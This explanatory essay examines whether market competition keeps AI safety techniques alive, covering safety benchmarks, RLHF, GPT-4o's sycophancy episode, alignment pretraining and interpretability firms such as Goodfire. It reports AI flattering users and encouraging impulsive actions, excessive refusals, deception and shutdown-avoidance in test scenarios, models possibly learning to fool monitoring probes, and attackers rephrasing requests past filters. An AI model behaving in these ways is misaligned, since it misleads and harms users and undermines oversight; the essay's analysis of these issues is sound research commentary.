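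A small change in how calibration is measured can greatly change how closely the score tracks accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each reports that level of confidence in its answers. Both are perfectly calibrated, since their confidence matches their accuracy. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

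Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, raised good objections. One argued that the correlations describe the history of AI more than the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have usually received more safety work, so capability and safety scores can rise together without one causing the other. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation could become positive. A researcher could also change a result by choosing different models. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which safety problems will persist.

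Another reader pointed out that a benchmark can rank models by capability even if their scores barely differ. A company could then gain little by reporting its score, so the size of the increase in scores matters too. The author who replied accepted that the paper could have made this clearer.

Most later studies found that more capable models aren't reliably safer. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning physical actions, such as a robot's. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while a measure of safety awareness ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale used above) between models' general capability and tendency to act safely. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses scenarios about human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored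 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when they operated a computer over many steps. The link was clearest for proprietary models, probably in part because their developers had trained them for safety. This fits the objection that capable models may be safer because developers have done more safety work on them.

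A small sample can also produce a spurious trade-off. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models recognised harmless behaviour by AI agents with how rarely they carried out harmful tasks. With seven models the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models it was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

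Safety may also be too varied for a single correlation with profit to describe. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between them: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models and found that those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Customers value truthful answers and dislike needless refusals, so truthfulness could well correlate positively with profit and strict refusal negatively.

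### The part of a technique that sells

Competition can also remove the unprofitable part of a technique that is profitable as a whole, while leaving the technique's name in place. Suppose a monitoring tool has two parts. One catches false statements, costs $5m a year and brings in $12m. The other catches requests for help with weapons, costs $4m a year and brings in nothing. The tool earns the developer $3m a year, but would earn $7m without the second part. The developer could stop maintaining that part and still truthfully say that it uses the tool.

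Ren and colleagues describe a similar change in research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems on tasks that they can't fully check themselves. Researchers increasingly used the term for giving models feedback on each step of their work and for making them better at mathematics. Such methods may still help with supervision, but a developer would also want them for an ordinary product. Scores on two of the datasets used in this research had correlations of 78% and 89% with general capability.

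The measures can change too. Early research on how well models cope with corrupted data proposed measures that adjusted for general ability. Ren and colleagues report that later research drifted towards measures that rise with general ability. They expect strong pressure for this shift whenever researchers can improve a popular safety score simply by making a model more capable.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows how a company might miss the loss. One of its questions states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning tests than to their scores on other bias tests. When companies release a new model, BBQ accuracy is often the only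 bias result they report.

None of this proves that a company deliberately removed the unprofitable part of a safety technique. Ren and colleagues also blame public relations and researchers' need to attract grants, and a term can change meaning without anyone planning it. But a developer that judges its safety work by a test of general ability could let the unprofitable part weaken while its scores on that test kept rising.

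## Training methods that became product features

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best AI example of a safety technique that also improved the product. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed it, and AE Studio's comparison with clean energy relies on its commercial success. Because no law required developers to adopt RLHF, its history can show whether safety work sometimes earns more than it costs, but not whether a safety rule does. Whether the work itself is profitable is the part of the strong version that matters most for the survival claim.

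### From safety research to InstructGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to then thought the judgements were too expensive for the method to be practical. Christiano expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and because an AI might behave well until it was able to do serious harm. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study those failures and try to fix them. The early experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later applied the method to summarising text.

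InstructGPT brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's paying customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they made it from GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate, and ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The final reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI was fitting the method to its product from the start.

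The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

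The imitation and reinforcement steps that produced these gains in the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. Jan Leike's estimate of 5–20% was higher because it also covered researchers and raters.

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and warned that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They reduced it by also training the model to predict ordinary text during the reinforcement step, as in GPT-3's original training. This recovered much of the loss, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on one test of common sense, though still lower on translation and two reading tests. A simpler remedy, keeping the model closer to its starting point, worked less well.

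InstructGPT had a low cost (c in the survival condition) and apparently brought in high extra revenue or savings (v). Ouyang and colleagues measured what people preferred, not what OpenAI earned, but customers are likely to pay more for a model whose answers they prefer.

### A cost that became a gain in larger models

The alignment tax can depend on model size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested RLHF at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters. RLHF made small models worse at a wide range of tasks. After RLHF, the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better on questions given without examples and equally well on questions given with a few examples.

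The benefit extended to skills that the feedback barely covered. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had already been trained on Python code, and the larger ones got better at programming. They thought this was probably because the models had become better at following instructions in general. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models best. Still, a developer that had tried RLHF only on small models could easily have concluded that it reduced performance too much to be worth using.

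Bai and colleagues also trained their models specifically to be harmless, which Ouyang and colleagues did not. They collected two sets of conversations. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the better of two answers. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other.

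Larger reward models were better at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, the smallest model's accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by 7.4%, but the largest model's fell by only 1.5%. The trained assistants also tended to refuse too readily, since a flat refusal was an easy way to score well on harmlessness. The crowdworkers had marked only the worse answers, so the assistants could learn little from the data about how to respond well to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues partly corrected the excessive refusals by using more prompts about helpfulness.

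RLHF as a whole therefore had a negative alignment tax in large models, but its harmlessness training still had a positive one. This supports the objection from AE Studio's reader that a developer could train for helpfulness alone.

### Did commercial success help safety?

Some people in AI safety think that research on RLHF did more to speed up commercial AI than to make it safe. Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that RLHF was not yet very important to revenue, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered. He also thought that keeping AI less useful would lead people to underestimate it, making progress faster and more abrupt when they caught up. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

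One critic replied that ChatGPT had just become a huge success and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10bn to investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to better underlying models and to a free chat interface that anyone could use. The two disagreed less by the end of the exchange. Christiano thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic thought it would have arrived eight to sixteen weeks later.

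Another reader suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product based largely on how rarely it embarrasses them. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023 and had apparently not been through RLHF. Others blamed its behavior on poor training data, so this case is weak evidence. If the reader is right, some harmlessness has commercial value even if no customer asks for it.

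The more valuable RLHF was to companies, the more likely they were to develop it without help from safety researchers. Christiano answered that starting early let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. He conceded that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on models the size of GPT-3, so researchers might have lost little by waiting.

Both sides' estimates are at best informed guesses. But the dispute points to a downside that the alignment tax leaves out. A safety technique that makes AI more profitable also gives companies a reason to build stronger models sooner, and other people bear part of the risk from those models.

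### How user approval weakened a safeguard

RLHF makes a model safer only to the extent that people reward safe answers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their contractors, OpenAI's researchers and its customers all influenced what InstructGPT learned. They also warned that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want.

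OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model much more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trained its models on several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

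A small shift in the weights on reward signals can reverse what a model learns. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though the primary signal is the same.

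OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days it began to reverse the update, and it later promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users who tried the new version of ChatGPT were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

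The reversal did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which was also too flattering, because an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding, a performance tax OpenAI chose not to accept. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show why excessive agreement is a safety problem, though they don't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

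In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

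Demand for the old model was intense but not widespread. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. That was perhaps 100,000 people. Many of them protested, but OpenAI retired the model anyway.

### How much flattery users want

Experiments since then suggest that users like sycophancy only up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some talked to a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones, and the rest talked to one the researchers had made less sycophantic.

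Participants rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Part of the harm therefore fell on the other person in the conflict, who was not any AI company's customer in that conversation.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found a similar preference when people could compare styles directly. In this 2026 study, 500 participants talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

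Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 participants a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. A typical model was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's first inclination. Instructing the model to be more sycophantic raised the gap to 59 points, but participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

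These results are more compatible than they first seem. Users preferred normal sycophancy to less of it in Cheng and colleagues' study and to more of it in Conlon and Schwardmann's, though the tasks were very different. Competition may therefore punish extreme flattery, as it did in April 2025, without rewarding developers for reducing flattery below the level users enjoy.

The training data show a similar mixture. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements, including one from Bai and colleagues. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often people preferred the less agreeable one.

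| Who compared the answers | All claims by users | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Bai and colleagues | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Agreeing with a valid claim is fine, so the first two columns are mostly harmless. The last column is more worrying, because the Chatbot Arena visitors strongly favoured answers that endorsed bad moral claims. They were choosing what they personally liked, as ordinary customers do. The annotators in five countries slightly preferred answers that corrected the user. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing its raters and instructions carefully, but it has to be willing to go against what at least some users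 prefer.

Newer product features such as memory add to the pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Customers may value an assistant that remembers them, so a developer that removed the feature could lose sales.

### Cheaper safety training

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, and this has brought back the alignment tax in a new form. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how training a model to reason better can make it less safe, and how restoring its safety can then weaken its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures this tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score during safety training.

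Researchers are trying several ways to reduce this tax:

- *ThinkSafe* has the model write its own safety examples. Earlier methods typically copied safe answers and reasoning from a larger model.
- *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for results that a program can check.
- A method called RPSA, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers in its review of earlier work, leaves unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

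Alignment pretraining starts much earlier, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. That text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or disobey people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to behave like the AIs it reads about. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave some of them millions of artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. These documents made up only about 1% of the training text.

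Tice and colleagues then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios on topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents 9%. On scenarios the documents had not covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI helped less, lowering the rate on the first set of scenarios to 31%.

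The advantage remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the added documents. A developer may not need to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as using them throughout. In that comparison, the models chose the bad action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively.

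Models trained with the documents did modestly worse on seven tests of ability. The ordinary model averaged 49%, compared with 45% when the documents were included throughout pretraining and 47% when Tice and colleagues added them late. Some drops were larger, such as from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Part of the difference may be chance, because each model was trained only once due to the expense.

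A loss of two to four points is modest, and Tice and colleagues reasonably argue that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that has only minor drawbacks and fits into their existing process. In a close race, though, a developer could still gain a small advantage by leaving it out, and few customers would notice the behaviour that the scenarios measure.

It is also uncertain how well the method works on the most capable models. The scenarios were simple choices between two actions, and the models were small and had no training in extended reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from later studies of similar methods. The benefit lasted through further reinforcement learning in some studies, but in another it tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, with no clear improvement on realistic tasks.

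### Which protections customers paid for

RLHF provides several kinds of protection, and of these, customers had the strongest reason to pay for instruction-following. It also makes models safer, since a model that ignores what people ask is hard to control. Customers also benefit directly when models invent fewer facts.

Companies also value less offensive language commercially, because they don't want their chatbots to insult people. But InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful answers. Without that request the two were about equally toxic, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which protects other people only if the user means well.

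Developers had to train models separately to refuse harmful requests. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Developers still train their models to refuse, and many add separate filters, but customers who make harmful requests would prefer models without these safeguards. Ordinary customers are also slightly worse off when a model refuses an innocent request.

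Companies have the least commercial incentive to train models to be honest in ways users dislike. A person who wants reassurance after a quarrel may rate a truthful answer lower and use the product less, even if it would have been better for everyone involved. Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest, even though they asked their crowdworkers to prefer honest answers and their larger models became more truthful on a standard test.

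Good behaviour when nobody is watching is even harder to sell, and RLHF doesn't reward it directly. Raters can judge only what they see, so an answer that looks fine but hides a problem earns the same reward as one without a problem. The public safety data that Tice and colleagues used in later training mostly covered misuse and toxic language, not deception or attempts to gain power. After that training, the model that had learned from stories of well-behaved AI chose the bad action slightly more often than before.

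## Interpretability as a product

Interpretability might show developers how a model arrives at its answers, which raters in RLHF never see. Some companies now hope to sell interpretability.

### Amodei's commercial plan

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. He added that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability. If the plan worked, competition would increase safety research, because each developer would fear losing customers to a rival that better understood its own models.

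Amodei thought AI companies were already losing business because nobody could see inside their models. AI is not used for some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on how it might fail, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Better interpretability could help set those limits.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that interpretability had no commercial value for roughly the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that he was only starting to see a distant prospect of any. Anthropic kept a team on it throughout, despite fierce competition, because it saw understanding models as a public good. In the survival condition, v was about zero and Anthropic paid c with money that it could have spent on its products. By funding the research for reasons other than profit,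 Anthropic kept it going until someone might find a profitable use for it.

This is only weak evidence against the survival claim. Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had good reason to pick a flattering example. Interpretability was also a research programme, not a safeguard that made Anthropic's models slower or less useful, and a company under competition can sustain a research team more easily than a lasting loss of performance. But if Anthropic had demanded a profit from the start, it would have dropped the work before anyone knew whether it had commercial uses.

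Anthropic also published all of this research, which makes a unique advantage harder to keep. To stay ahead, it would have to apply the methods better than its rivals or stop publishing some of them.

Eric Ho, who later co-founded Goodfire, made a broader case for safety businesses in December 2023. According to a profile of Goodfire by Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, Ho argued that companies could grow much faster than non-profits and draw on different sources of money. Ho also expected start-ups working on short-term safety problems to become well placed to work on long-term ones. For that to happen, the tools customers buy would also have to be useful against the larger risks.

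### Goodfire's business

Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Its first product, Ember, let customers find concepts inside open models such as Meta's Llama and make those concepts stronger or weaker. A customer could, for example, search for the concept of conciseness and turn it up to get shorter answers.

Contrary Research reports that Ember cost between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens, depending on model size, and that each organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that used the larger model at that limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000, so a thousand such customers would have brought in about $50m. Ember could hardly have become a large business on those terms, though Goodfire may have agreed different terms with big customers.

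Goodfire has since moved towards closer work with fewer organisations. In February 2026 it raised $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announces the investment and describes a platform for examining, changing and monitoring models, which the company uses in its own research and with customers. Its named partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the biological research organisation Arc Institute, and Prima Mente, which built a biological model that Goodfire studied. Earlier partners included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Contrary Research says these early partners reported benefits such as better scores on safety tests and faster checks for personal data, but gives no figures.

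The announcement doesn't state which partners pay Goodfire, whether any has renewed a contract, or how much revenue the company earns. Its $1.25bn valuation reflects what investors expect it to become, so it is not evidence that customers have gained anything. Better evidence comes from measuring what the tools do and comparing them with the alternatives.

### Monitoring for misuse

The best-supported commercial use of interpretability is a cheap filter for dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests to Gemini, Google's main AI model, for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

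The obvious alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every request. This works well, but can double the cost of running the product if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is far cheaper because it uses numbers that the main model has already calculated. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro at this task, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

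The probe can also be combined with a language model. The system accepts requests that the probe scores very low, treats those it scores very high as attacks, and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. When the language model read 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. It could also outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. If checking every request with Flash cost $10m a year, the combination would cost about $200,000 and the probe alone less than $1,000, leaving aside the researchers' salaries.

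Long requests were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its score over the whole text, so a 100-word request for malware hidden in a 10,000-word document hardly changes the result. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that respond to the most suspicious passage instead. They could have trained ordinary probes on long documents, but that would have made training more than ten times as expensive.

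The probes do little to stop an attacker who keeps changing a request until it gets through, and the paper cites research suggesting that this may be impossible to prevent. A language model used as a filter has the same weakness, so this is a limit on monitoring in general more than a reason to prefer the expensive method.

Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests when choosing how readily the filter should act. Attacks are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the filter wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A million requests would then contain 100 attacks and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Many of the people affected would be programmers or security staff, whose legitimate requests look much like an attacker's.

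Google's probes are a clear case of a safety technique becoming cheaper under pressure, as the weak version of the Porter hypothesis predicts. They lower c and probably reduce the sales lost to false alarms. They don't give most customers a new reason to pay, and Google would save even more with no filter. But a safeguard that costs almost nothing needs very little pressure to stay in use.

### Reducing false statements

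Customers have a more direct reason to pay for accurate answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested whether Goodfire's methods could make a model state fewer falsehoods. They used Gemma 3, a small open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions requiring long factual answers.

Their method has four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
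2. When a claim looks doubtful, the system asks Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the response, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning trains Gemma to give responses that score well.

The probes were trained on the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that could search the web. They then scored each response at about 1/90 of Gemini's cost.

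The complete system reduced false claims by 58% without lowering Gemma's scores on standard tests. For every 100 false claims the original model made, training eliminated 10 by making the model itself more accurate, and direct corrections eliminated 13. Another 35 disappeared because the system placed each correction in the answer as Gemma was writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

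A customer that took only the retrained model, without the probes, would therefore get a small part of the benefit. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 possible responses to each doubtful claim and keeping the best, although Prasad and colleagues found that leaving this out made only a slight difference. The original Gemma, with probes and corrections but no extra training, made about 31% fewer false claims. A developer could get more than half of the improvement that way, without using interpretability in training at all. (Some researchers think that training on a probe's score may teach a model to fool the probe.)

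These results show that probes can replace an expensive judge, but not that a buyer should choose this system over a more capable model with web search, which many customers can already get. The system probably makes the most sense for companies that run their own small models and need to keep costs down.

### Finding faults in training data

Developers train models on pairs of better and worse answers, which can teach a model things nobody intended. A collection may hold hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read. Developers usually train the model, test it, and then try to guess which pairs caused any new problem.

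Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to look for such problems before training. Goodfire runs the data through a model whose internal concepts it has already identified. Based on which concepts appear, it predicts which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned. Goodfire is adding the method to Silico, its platform for designing models.

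Most of the tests used Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs. Training on Dolci made models more capable but also more willing to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which a user presents a dangerous request as fiction and the answer marked as better complies. After Goodfire corrected for these examples, models gained about as much ability as before without becoming less safe.

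Goodfire could reduce but not remove two other faults. The training also taught models to supply web links that were almost always invented, and to praise users for profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Goodfire also found that the data made models prone to writing stories in which characters relaxing in a pond kill the fish by passing gas. No developer would have thought to test for that, so a search that doesn't require developers to specify the problem in advance has some value.

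A simpler method is to train a probe for one known problem and use it to find the training examples responsible. Goodfire tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to comply with certain harmful requests. Removing the examples the probe flagged and retraining the model reduced this behaviour by 63%, while swapping their "better" and "worse" labels instead reduced it by 78%. The method worked better than the alternatives, which included having a language model judge the data, and cost a tenth as much once the probe was trained.

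Interpretability therefore has measured advantages here over reading the data with a language model, but Goodfire has not published how much time or money the method saves a paying developer. Dolci belongs to Ai2, a non-profit institute that also publishes its training recipes and unfinished versions of its models. Ai2 (2026) explains that Goodfire relied on this openness to trace behaviour back to individual examples. Most commercial developers keep such material secret, so they would have to give Goodfire access to it or build similar tools themselves.

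This use fits the idea that harmful behaviour and ordinary faults can share a cause. A developer that searches its data for invented links may also find the examples that weaken its model's refusals, though it would still have to decide whether to fix both.

### Scientific discovery and explained decisions

Some scientific models predict things that their users don't know how to predict, and interpretability might reveal how the models do it. Goodfire studied Prima Mente's model of epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect how genes work, and in January 2026 reported a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. Goodfire calls this the first major discovery in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind.

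A new biomarker could be worth a great deal if it led to a better test. Goodfire's announcement doesn't compare the accuracy of its biomarkers with that of existing tests, or of biomarkers that researchers could have found by ordinary statistical analysis of the same data. Biomarkers also have to work on new groups of patients before doctors can rely on them, so the commercial value of Goodfire's is still unknown.

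Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute shows how hard it is to tell a discovery from evidence that an interpretability method works. Researchers found patterns inside Evo 2, a model of DNA, that matched known biological features such as the boundaries between different parts of a gene. The matches suggest that the method picks up real biology, but biologists already knew about these features.

In 2025, Amodei stressed explaining decisions more than any other use of interpretability. His example was mortgage assessments, where lenders have to be able to explain their decisions and so can't use a model that nobody understands. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho on the investor's website, also lists explaining decisions as a use, along with complying with safety rules and finding the causes of failures.

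Neither gives a measured result. A bank could instead use a simple scoring formula that adds and subtracts points for income, debts and missed payments, and anyone could read the reasons for a refusal directly from it. To justify the extra trouble, a language model would have to predict repayment much better, and its explanation would have to describe what the model really did, not just sound plausible. Demand for explanations may therefore be strong without creating demand for this kind of interpretability.

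### Doubts about the market

In early 2026, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the paper on Gemini's probes, wrote that researchers hadn't really shown that a model's internal activity was important for anything except probes for misuse (*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, and the discussion below it). Nanda did not trust any existing lie detectors for models. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Nanda thought those uses were experimental and that Anthropic's decisions about whether to release a model did not depend on them.

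Nanda also doubted that Goodfire could make much money from the leading AI developers, because there were only about five of them and each could pay once for a useful idea and then develop it with its own staff. None would pay much more than the cost of rediscovering the idea, which Nanda put at no more than about $25m and probably much less. If all five paid $25m, Goodfire would earn $125m, less than it had just raised from investors. Nanda thought companies that adapt open models to their own needs were more promising customers, because there were many more of them and they had less expertise.

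One critic in the discussion couldn't see how Goodfire would make the $1.2bn or more in profits that investors seemed to expect unless it helped train the most advanced models. Nanda thought reliable scientific discoveries could be lucrative, but also that investors might be making a speculative bet on an exciting technology.

The history of misuse probes supports Nanda's point about in-house expertise. The probes are the most convincing use of interpretability so far, but they earned nothing for an outside supplier because Google DeepMind built them itself. Goodfire's plan needs an outside supplier to succeed, but Amodei's doesn't, because Anthropic could profit by using its own research to improve its own models.

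### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI, one of the five possible customers, were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times and considered buying it for more than four times its February valuation.

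This suggests that a developer may value interpretability more after an accident. In the survival condition, d rises when a developer realises how much a failure can cost it. A company that can't explain why its model caused a breach can't be confident that it has fixed the problem, and behavioural tests may not reveal the cause.

The price is still poor evidence of what Goodfire's tools are worth to customers. A buyer would also get the company's researchers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of one of them, Nick Cammarata. Nanda had already suggested that a leading developer might buy Goodfire for its staff, even if it wouldn't pay much for a single method.

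Goodfire reportedly refused the offer because it thought it could be more useful as an independent company. On 16 November OpenAI instead announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to look for problems during training and help OpenAI fix them.

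The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. Under the terms he quotes, which don't mention a fee, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo Research, another of the four, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from them simply because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's role is therefore closer to a supplier's than an auditor's.

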